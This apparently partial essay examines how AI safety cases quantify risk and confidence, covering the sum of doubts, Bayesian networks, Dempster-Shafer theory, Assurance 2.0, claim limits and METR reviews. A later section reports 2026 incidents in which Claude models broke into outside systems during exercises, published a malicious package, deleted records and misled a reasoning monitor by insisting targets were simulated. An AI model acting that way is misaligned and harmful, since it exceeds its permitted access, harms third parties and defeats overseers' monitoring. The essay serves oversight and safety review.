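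The 10% is a guess, and a model able to deceive its overseers would not necessarily do so. Anthropic also acknowledges the dependence. It lists stronger covert capabilities among the limitations of its analysis, and thezvi reports that it accepts that many other claims would fail without Claim 1. But a regulator still lacks a second version of the table, filled in on the assumption that Claim 1 is false, which Anthropic could supply without running any new tests.

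### Words or ranges

Developers can reasonably defend using words instead of numbers. Nobody has measured the probability of pervasive misalignment, and a figure such as 0.3% would look as though somebody had. Readers would quote it without its caveats and multiply it by other figures of the same quality. They could also take a number to mean that people agree when they don't. In the part of the August report on automated research, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic says its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood.

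A range avoids most of these objections, though they are good objections to a single number. "Between 0.1% and 5%" does not imply a precise estimate, and a developer whose staff disagree can publish a range wide enough to include all their estimates. Anthropic came close to this in February, when it gave 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a catastrophe.

When an estimate is given as a range of numbers rather than a word, a reviewer can check whether the arithmetic holds at both ends, and two people can find out whether they agree. Agreement is surprisingly hard to establish with words. In 2025, Bowman and colleagues put the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its review of their report, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low". That wording doesn't show whether METR meant the same thing or thought the risk was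 several times higher.

Words are probably the honest choice for a judgement that stands alone. But a developer that puts its judgements into a formula is claiming that they can be multiplied and added, so it should give the reader numerical ranges. It can keep the words if it publishes a scale that defines them, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. On that scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. If Claim 3 used the same scale, it would allow up to a 10% chance of severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic presumably means a much smaller probability, and publishing its own scale would let it specify how small.

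## Can confidence in the whole argument be calculated?

A developer that gives a range for every risk will still be surer of some claims than others. A regulator deciding on the whole case needs to know how much doubt remains about the top-level claim.

### Adding up the doubts

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of each premise's chance of being false.

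The invented company could put its case as five premises:

- The model will face no more than 800 serious attempts at misuse a year.
- No more than 1% of them will pass the filter.
- The monitor will miss no more than 10% of those.
- No more than 1% of the missed attempts will succeed.
- Theft of the model, and any other route outside the company's table, will add no more than 0.002 severe incidents a year.

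The first four premises give 800 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.008 severe incidents a year. The fifth brings the total to 0.01, which is exactly the limit, so the top-level claim is true if all five premises are. Suppose the company is 95% confident in each premise. The five 5% doubts add up to 25%, so its confidence in the top-level claim should be at least 75%, however the premises are related. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

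Suppose the company says it is 95% confident in the top-level claim. A reviewer can object without re-estimating any premise, because the company's own figures guarantee only 75%. The 95% could still be right. The premises may tend to be true or false together, or the company may stay within the limit even if one premise is false, as it would with 1,000 attempts and a filter that let through only 0.1%. But the company would have to argue this in its case. To guarantee 95% from these premises alone, its confidence in them would have to average 99%.

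Sometimes a reviewer can show that a stated confidence is wrong, not just unsupported. If the conclusion can't be true unless every premise is, it is inconsistent to be more confident in the conclusion than in the least certain premise. For example, a developer who is 70% sure of having fixed a particular fault can't be 90% sure of having fixed that fault and seven others.

The sum of doubts becomes less useful as arguments grow. With 20 premises at 95% confidence each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the conclusion is zero. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that take more account of how the premises relate.

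### Bayesian networks

To build a Bayesian network, the analyst draws a node for each uncertain matter and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. A node with no incoming arrows needs a single probability. Every other node needs a table with a probability for each combination of states of the nodes that affect it. Software then calculates how likely each state of each node is, and updates the results when the analyst learns something new.

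*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a software-testing example in which the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The software has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is, and 50% if it isn't. Programmers also use the specification to build the test oracle, which decides whether a test result counts as a pass. The oracle has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is, but only 2% if it isn't, so one mistake in the specification can cause errors in both the software and the oracle used to check it. Incorrect software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with an incorrect one.

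These inputs are enough to calculate how often incorrect software would pass. The software has a 0.0149 chance of being incorrect (0.99 × 0.01 under a correct specification plus 0.01 × 0.50 under a wrong one). The oracle is correct in about 64% of those cases, so incorrect software would pass about 14% of the time (0.64 × 5% + 0.36 × 30%).

Bloomfield and Rushby, who used a commercial program, report 33%, but their printed inputs give 14%, perhaps because the program held a different version of the tables. They also report that the figure falls to 13% if the developer first checks that the specification is testable. With the printed inputs, it falls to about 8%. The check helps in both versions, which fits their view that the relationships between the nodes matter more than the values, since they made up the inputs. In a real safety case, however, somebody would quote the 33%, and a reviewer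 with a calculator could find the discrepancy.

Bayesian networks also need many inputs. A node that depends on five yes-or-no variables needs a table with 32 entries, and experts would have to supply most of them.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence, much as Lohn did with his half-seen die. For a claim that is either true or false, the analyst divides 100% between "true", "false" and "can't tell". Belief in the claim is the share given to "true", and its plausibility is the share given to "true" plus the share given to "can't tell".

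Suppose an expert asked whether the company's test attempts resemble real ones gives 60% to "true", 10% to "false" and 30% to "can't tell". A second expert gives 70%, 10% and 20%. Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying the shares for each pair of answers. "True" gets the pairs in which both experts say "true" or one does and the other can't tell: 0.42 + 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.75. By the same method, "false" and "can't tell" get 0.06 each. The remaining 0.13 comes from contradictory pairs. The rule discards these and scales up the rest, which gives 86% for "true" and 7% for each of the others.

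The rise to 86% makes sense only if the two experts relied on separate evidence. Discarding contradictions can also produce absurd results. Suppose one investigator of an incident assigns a 99% probability to theft and 1% to sabotage by an employee, while another assigns 99% to a faulty filter and 1% to sabotage. Sabotage is the only explanation both consider possible, so the rule gives it a probability of 100%.

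Bloomfield and Rushby point out that researchers have questioned this rule and proposed many replacements. They accept that such methods may be suitable for weighing evidence, but think these methods represent the later steps of an argument poorly.

### The method for Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to writing and reviewing safety cases. It allows only a few kinds of argument step. In each step, the subclaims should guarantee the claim above them. If this depends on a condition, such as a list of hazards being complete, the writer states that condition as a separate "side-claim". Reviewers then search for defeaters, and the writer must resolve each one or openly accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. Researchers have applied the approach to a safety case from Google DeepMind.

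In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They wanted reviewers to consider the positive case, the doubts and objections people had raised, and the doubts that remained. They calculated probabilities as part of the positive case, but mainly for less critical systems and for assessing the remaining doubts.

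By 2025 they no longer recommended their original calculations (the sum of doubts and simple multiplication) for general use, because the results were always very low for large arguments and hardly depended on how an argument was built. In their new method, the reviewer estimates confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence, then works up through the argument, choosing a formula at each step according to how the subclaims are related. The table shows their results for three subclaims with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%.

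| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
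| One covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent lines of evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three subclaims can therefore support a confidence of 55% or 99.7%. A reviewer should check how the developer classified each step before considering whether a subclaim should be assigned 85% or 90%.

The new method is consistent with the position Bloomfield and Rushby took in 2022. They still put logical soundness and the search for defeaters first, and calculate confidence only once an argument has passed both. They see the number as an addition that can reveal weak spots or help compare two arguments. But the calculation produces a single number for the whole case, and a busy official may well read only that number.

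### A small argument worked through

Suppose the invented company has now tested its filter and monitor together and kept a year of records. It claims that misuse of its service will add no more than 0.008 severe incidents a year and that theft of the model will add no more than 0.002. The confidence figures are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The joint test (95%) and the year's records (80%) both support the claim that at most 0.1% of attempts get past the two defences | 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 | 99% |
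| Side-claim: the test and the records are independent evidence (95%) | 99% × 95% | 94% |
| Given this, there will be at most 800 attempts, and at most 1% of those that get through will succeed (90%) | 94% × 90% | 85% |
| Theft stays within its allowance (75%) and accounts for 30% of the concern | 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 75% | 82% |
| Side-claim: there is no third route (95%) | 82% × 95% | 78% |

After the second step, confidence in the defences is 94%, so adding favourable evidence has lowered it slightly from the 95% that the joint test provided by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar example, in which testing at 95% and a separate analysis at 90% give 99.5%, but a side-claim at 90% reduces this to 89.5%. They conclude that a second line of evidence adds little when its independence is doubtful. But the multiplication assumes that no confidence remains if the side-claim fails, although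 the first test would still provide some, so the result is better read as a cautious minimum.

The fourth step errs in the other direction, by overstating confidence. The company's claim is true only if misuse and theft both stay within their allowances, so confidence in it can't exceed the 75% for theft. The weighted average gives 82%, which falls only to 78% after the last side-claim is included. A weighted average is correct when only one part applies at a time, as when a car drives either by day or by night. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend it for separate hazards and for the components of a system, where a failure in any part can make the whole claim false. For such claims, a reviewer should compare the average with the confidence in the weakest necessary subclaim.

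### Twelve earlier techniques

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related ways of weighing evidence, and one used weighted averages.

They first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed it to see whether the result remained plausible. They kept the original rules, weights and inputs where possible, so that supporters couldn't easily dismiss the counterexamples as misuse. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not reproduce a worked example for two of the others, and the example for the third wasn't suited to variation.

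Several techniques let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one test, Graydon and Holloway took an argument about 21 hazards and calculated a score of 0.801 for how well the evidence supported safety. They then changed the evidence about one hazard so that it counted heavily against safety. The score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. Next they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence about it hadn't changed, but the score fell to 0.079.

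Another technique rated a hazard log partly on whether someone independent had checked it and whether there was information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log written by one engineer and checked by another, both with records proving them hopelessly incompetent. The log could still get a high trustworthiness rating.

A third technique used a Bayesian network that treated the frequency and severity of failures separately. It couldn't distinguish a system with rare disasters and frequent trifles from one with frequent disasters and rare trifles. The expected harm was about a million times greater in the second. (Graydon and Holloway print 10 as the risk of the safer system, but the failures they list add up to about 1.)

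In a fourth case, the example started with 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete and 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Lowering the first figure to 0.1% reduced the second only to 86.4%. According to the calculation, then, someone who had almost no confidence that the list was complete would still be confident that the system was safe.

A counterexample doesn't show that a technique is usually wrong, but Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on each technique's supporters and found little evidence in their papers. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but apparently used the same answers to set up its technique and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate, but their opinions don't show whether it does.

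### Does the newer method escape these objections?

Bloomfield and Rushby say their method isn't susceptible to these counterexamples. They are right about the one with the incomplete hazard list, because they treat the list's completeness as a side-claim. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and close to zero when nobody trusts the list.

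Their answer on hidden bad evidence is only partly convincing. They argue that a very weak subclaim would fail the check for soundness, so nobody would average it with strong ones. The check would catch a subclaim at 5% confidence, but one at 80% might pass. If 19 equally weighted subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 80%, the average is about 98%, although confidence that all 20 are true can't exceed 80%. A reviewer would notice this only by looking at the individual figures.

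The division into hazards can still affect the result. Two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an analyst splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, and weights all eleven equally, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because the smaller subclaims would normally have less evidence each and so deserve less confidence. A simpler safeguard is to divide the original subclaim's weight among the ten, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

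There is still no sign of the evidence that critics wanted that these techniques work. Graydon and Holloway suggested testing whether different people get similar results with a technique, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system produce similar confidence, and whether systems with low confidence have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby give worked examples but no such test.

### A panel of language models

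Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to AI, using its original calculations. They started from a published template for arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. One part of their expanded version claims that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do this, the developer must detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within another five, and take the model offline within one more.

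Multiplying illustrative confidences for these three claims and their side-claims gave 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, while summing the doubts guaranteed no minimum confidence above zero. To reach 95%, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence about events that depend on future attackers and on executives under pressure.

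Confidence in this argument stays low under the newer method. Bloomfield and Rushby got 22%, but only because they left out a side-claim with 80% confidence. They consider multiplication exactly right here because each stage depends on the one before. The low figure is therefore a fair result of the inputs, not a fault in the old method.

Barrett and colleagues also wanted estimates that outsiders could reproduce. They built a Delphi panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates in rounds until the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points, or for at most five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

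They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had appeared after the model's training data ended and whose answers were known by the time of the test. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't identify which events were more likely.

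The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was to hold. Seven got between 62% and 73%, including the objections that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, got 19%. The standard deviations over ten repetitions were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

The numbers are therefore fairly reproducible, but this doesn't make them accurate. Graydon and Holloway pointed out that always reporting medium confidence is repeatable too. Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. The panel also stops when its members agree and gives more weight to those who stick to their answers, whether or not the answers are right. A reviewer could learn more by running the questions through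 a different developer's model, or by adding cybersecurity questions with known answers.

### A number or a list of doubts

People have good reasons to want a number. Officials must often choose between imperfect options, and words can mislead them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, during the planning of which people understood "fair chance" differently. Numbers can also help identify where more work would help most. In the seven-day argument, Barrett and colleagues estimated that refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, but refuting the one about shutdowns would raise it only to 20%. This comparison can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe the 17%.

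Most practitioners seem unconvinced by quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and one positively. Relying on numbers can also lead people to overlook specific warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Challenger space shuttle was lost, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on calculated risks that understated the uncertainty.

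Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose marking each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both its source and the methods behind it are trustworthy. Where evidence is weaker, reviewers may still assume a claim if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. If a side-claim is false or uncertain, the claim that depends on it becomes uncertain, however strong the other evidence is.

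Hafver and colleagues give the example of a developer who claims that software finds cracks in photographs as well as an expert inspecting the real structure. The software matches experts who look at the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks in person. That doubt alone makes the top-level claim uncertain, and evidence on other points can't offset it. Hafver and colleagues would not accept an argument while such doubts remain. They haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

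For AI, this rule might mean accepting almost no safety cases, since a case about a new model will nearly always have open doubts. Marking claims as true also hides small doubts that add up. If reviewers require 95% confidence before they mark a claim as true, five premises marked this way guarantee only 75% confidence that all five are true.

A regulator could reasonably ask for both a confidence number and a list of unresolved doubts, and use the number only to object. If the stated confidence is higher than the premises support, the developer has to explain the difference or lower its claim. A high number shouldn't be enough for approval, particularly because it leaves out the chance that the whole argument is flawed. To decide on approval, the regulator would need the list, with the developer's reason for accepting each doubt.

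## How do reviewers recognise an implausible result?

A result can pass every check on its inputs and arithmetic and still be implausibly good. Reviewers look for such results with plausibility checks, which compare a result with something known independently. Most take a few minutes and require little from the developer except the result.

### One launch a day for 300 years

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he described how widely people at NASA disagreed about the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman restated the managers' figure in familiar terms: NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only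 one. (The exact figure is 274 years.)

Few people have an intuition for 1 in 100,000, but everyone knows that complicated machines in daily use break down. Feynman also compared the figure with a real record. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 50 for mature designs, and thought that special care might achieve 1 in 100 but probably not 1 in 1,000. The managers were therefore claiming that the shuttle was about 2,000 times as reliable as a mature rocket. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011, and lost two. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

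The invented company's result of 0.001 severe incidents a year can be restated in the same way. If a thousand companies ran the same service with the same defences, they would face 200,000 serious attempts at misuse a year, and one would succeed. Someone with a career in computer security or policing may find that hard to believe, and can say so without seeing any test results.

A number can still be right even if its restatement sounds strange. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, which sounds just as extreme, but craters and astronomical surveys support that estimate. A strange restatement is only a reason for the reviewer to ask where such confidence comes from. Reviewers also can't restate a rating of "very low" this way, because it contains no number.

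### How much evidence would the figure need?

A reviewer can also work out what someone would have to observe to know that a result is true. For example, aviation authorities want software failures that could crash an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether anyone could show that a program meets this standard before it goes into service.

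Suppose an assessor starts with no idea how reliable the program is and treats every failure rate λ as equally likely. After *T* hours of testing without a failure, high rates have become unlikely, and the probability density of λ is *T*e^(−λ*T*). The chance that the program then runs for another *t* hours without failing is

∫ e^(−λ*t*) × *T*e^(−λ*T*) dλ = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An assessor would have to watch the program run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

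Running many copies at once shortens testing, but it can still take too long. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to log that many hours.

An assessor who starts with a favourable opinion of the software needs less testing to reach high confidence in it. But to end a 1,000-hour test with an even chance of a million further hours without failure, the assessor needs a prior belief worth 999,000 hours of perfect operation. Almost all the confidence then comes from the prior belief rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered what could justify such a belief, including a good development process, experience with similar programs, and mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. They concluded that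 none of these came close to justifying it. The software might well be as reliable as the authorities wanted, but nobody could know this in advance.

The same calculation works for yearly rates.

| Claimed rate | Record without an event needed for a 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 0.01 a year (the invented company's limit) | 300 years |
| 0.001 a year (its claim) | 3,000 years |
| One in a billion flight hours (aviation) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
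| One in ten million a year (the threshold in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues) | 30 million years |

No AI developer will ever have such a record, so a claim of this size always rests partly on inference, and a reviewer can measure how much. According to the invented company's table, only 0.05% of attempts get past both the filter and the monitor. Showing this directly would take about 6,000 varied attempts with none getting past both. The company made only 400 attempts, and none of them tested the two defences together. The rest of its confidence comes from multiplying the separate results for each defence.

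A short record without major incidents can't distinguish a very low risk from a moderate one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) based some of its confidence on the weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use without a major incident. Taken alone, five such weeks give a 95% upper confidence bound of three major incidents every five weeks. This rules out a model that causes major incidents very frequently, so METR could reasonably take some reassurance from it.

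### Claim limits

Some regulators have turned this reasoning into a rule by setting claim limits. A claim limit is a value beyond which a regulator will not accept a reliability claim without exceptional evidence, even if the developer's calculation supports it.

In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a limit on claims about common-cause failure, in which a shared cause disables all of a plant's duplicated equipment. Operators should generally not claim that this will happen less often than once in 100,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the equipment has to act. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, it may expect a figure of once in 10,000 demands or even once in 1,000.

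The lowest failure rate usually claimed for software is 1 in 10,000 demands. ONR and other nuclear regulators have agreed to treat any stronger claim for a single software-based system with extreme caution. One reason is the amount of testing needed. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%. Another reason is that software faults are mistakes in the design or the code, so every copy has them and a second copy gives no protection. An operator who needs more reliability has to add a different kind of system. When British regulators assessed the EPR, a French reactor design, they objected to how much it relied on computerised protection. The designers lowered their reliability claims and added a backup that used no computers.

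Under a claim limit, a developer with excellent evidence gets no more credit than one with good evidence, and experts set the limit itself by judgement. But the regulator can reject an overconfident result without first finding the flaw in the calculation.

There is no established claim limit for AI safeguards, but a reviewer can try several values. The invented company claims that 1 attempt in 2,000 gets past its two defences, which ONR's usual limit for software would allow. If a regulator would credit the two together with no better than 1 in 1,000, the calculation becomes 200 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.002 severe incidents a year, still well within the limit on incidents. At 1 in 100, the result is 0.02, and the claim fails. The company's case therefore holds only if the regulator accepts that no more than 1 attempt in 200 gets past both defences. A regulator might not accept even that for a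 novel system under deliberate attack, since the nuclear figures are for equipment that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Each of these checks can cast doubt on a number without examining the analysis behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows how to include that doubt in the calculation. It discusses scientific arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could not destroy the Earth. Such an argument may give a tiny probability of disaster, but that probability holds only if the argument is sound. The theory behind it may be false, the model may omit something important, or someone may have miscalculated. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. They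 had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Either *A* is true or it isn't, so the probability of *X* splits into two parts:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

A developer usually reports only *P*(*X* given *A*). When that probability is very small, the second part can be much larger. The weighting is the same one a reviewer can apply to Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, except that here the doubtful claim is the whole argument.

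The formula works for expected numbers of incidents too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the invented company's argument is flawed, and that in this case the true rate is one severe incident a year. That rate isn't extravagant. It is what the company would face if its defences stopped only half of the 200 attempts and 1% of the rest succeeded. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

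This total is eleven times the company's claim and just above the limit of 0.01. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so better testing within the same argument hardly helps. If the company tests its filter on 3,000 attempts and lowers its estimate to 0.0001, the total is still about 0.0101. With its original estimate, the company stays within the limit only if it is at least 99.1% sure that its argument is sound.

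Nuijten and colleagues checked psychology articles and found that about one in eight of those with usable results contained an error that changed whether a finding was significant. These errors were only in the reported statistics, which are easier to get right than a model of how attackers behave.

#### Does this defeat every low estimate?

An obvious objection to the formula is that no risk could ever count as very small, not even the risk that a kettle explodes tomorrow morning, because any argument has some chance of being wrong.

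But the second part of the formula multiplies the chance of a flaw by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. An engineer's proof that kettles are safe may contain a mistake, but people boil billions of kettles and hardly any explode, so the risk is tiny even if the proof is wrong. The formula substantially raises the estimated risk only where an argument is the main reason for believing that the risk is low.

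The invented company could therefore look for a record that doesn't depend on its argument. Suppose 50 comparable models have each been in public use for two years, and none has led to a severe incident. Those 100 model-years give an upper confidence bound of about 0.03 incidents a year. If this is the rate when the argument fails, the total is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.0013, which is well within the limit. But if the new model is much more capable than the other 50, they aren't comparable, and their record is weak evidence about its incident rate.

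A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route can also help. Two arguments that each have a 1% chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, would both fail only once in 10,000 times. But the flaws may be related. If a tenth of the flaws in one would also ruin the other, the chance that both fail is about 0.11%, and the expected rate is about 0.002. The company would still be within its limit, but most of the benefit of a second argument depends on who makes it and what they take from the first.

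When a developer has neither a record nor a second argument, the objection is correct, and the reviewer should not accept the developer's very low estimate. The reviewer can still accept that the risk is small, but not that it is as small as calculated.

### Anthropic's ratings and the events of 2026

Auditors also compare estimates with later events, and several events in 2026 bore on Anthropic's risk ratings. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", almost the same words that Bowman and colleagues had used the previous autumn. In an interim assessment, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than before, and noted that the model would take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", even though it now called the risk misalignment and defined it more narrowly.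 The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about the change in rating.

#### The break-ins

On 30 July, between the interim assessment and the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. According to Anthropic's later assessment, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

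These events do not refute the "very low" rating, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the break-ins were far less severe. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't confirm the rating either, since six months without one would be likely even if the risk were much higher.

The break-ins do count against narrower claims on which the rating depends, such as the claim that staff would notice if a model behaved dangerously. As thezvi points out, nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search of past test runs. That search missed the fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a month before the February report on that model. According to Anthropic, the models never tried to conceal their actions. That supports the claim that they lack strong covert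 capabilities, but it makes the failure to notice more worrying, since unconcealed break-ins should be easier to catch.

A reviewer can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the reviewer was 90% confident that staff would notice a serious breach within weeks. If the reviewer is right about the staff, a breach has perhaps a 5% chance of going unnoticed for months; if not, the chance is perhaps 50%. One unnoticed breach then lowers the reviewer's confidence from 90% to about 47%, and a second, unrelated one would lower it to about 8%. Anthropic's four break-ins are related, because they all happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence than four separate failures would be.

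Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case in testing, because the model's firm claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. The filters on a publicly released model would have blocked all three of the main break-ins, but the exercises ran without them, as is normal in such testing.

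Anthropic also revised its first explanation of the break-ins. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it told Congress much the same in a letter, which it later walked back. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account of what they believed.

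#### The gap in the filters

The eleven months without biological weapons filters, which Anthropic disclosed in August, contradict the February report more directly. That report listed manual vetting of users exempt from the filters among Anthropic's safeguards. But The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access through the platforms for rating models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors had no procedures that could stop even an unsophisticated attacker. A single software setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert could reach a reviewer.

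The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Even if it had estimated the filters' failure rate perfectly, it could still have been wrong, because the estimate would not have applied to this traffic. This is the kind of flaw Ord and colleagues had in mind, and even a small one can overturn a low estimate. If one of the invented company's 200 attempts a year came through a channel where neither defence worked, it would add 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 severe incidents a year. The total would then be 0.011, which is above the limit, even though every number in the table would still be correct.

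Anthropic's search of the traffic found no clearly worrying misuse, and the gap doesn't show that anyone came close to building a weapon. If the search would have caught any contractor with serious intentions, the upper confidence bound on the share of such contractors is 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. At that rate, a service with 100 million users could have 6,000 such people, though contractors who rate chatbots for a living may not resemble the public.

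The Next Web also reports that Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for this risk from very low to low. This correction is better evidence about the quality of the ratings than the increase for misalignment. Anthropic's models became more capable between February and August, so both misalignment ratings could have been right when they were made. The corrected rating covers the same models at the same date as the original, so only Anthropic's knowledge had changed.

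Regulators could ask every developer to rate its previous report again with hindsight. After a few years, they would have a rough measure of how often such arguments turn out to be flawed. The formula uses this number, which reviewers now have to guess. So far, Anthropic has corrected at least one of its four February ratings. If each rating had only a 1% chance of needing correction, the probability of at least one correction would be about 4%. The sample is tiny, and the correction was by a single grade, but it gives little support for assuming a rate below 1%.

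## What have outside reviews of AI safety cases found?

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of safety cases by Anthropic. Each time, it agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating but found faults in the argument supporting that rating. A separate team reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind in April 2026. METR has since done further work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

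### How METR grades a claim

Starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR has assessed each major claim in three ways. *Analytical rigour* concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer has judged the strength of its evidence correctly. *Adequacy of information* concerns whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily fill. *Agreement* concerns whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, either in the developer's report or elsewhere. METR can therefore agree with a badly argued claim if it has other reasons to believe it.

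The reviewers also sort issues by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but, in METR's view, doesn't affect the main conclusion. A critical issue probably does affect it. For rigour and information, the most serious issue determines the grade, and a claim with only minor issues still counts as "sufficient".

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
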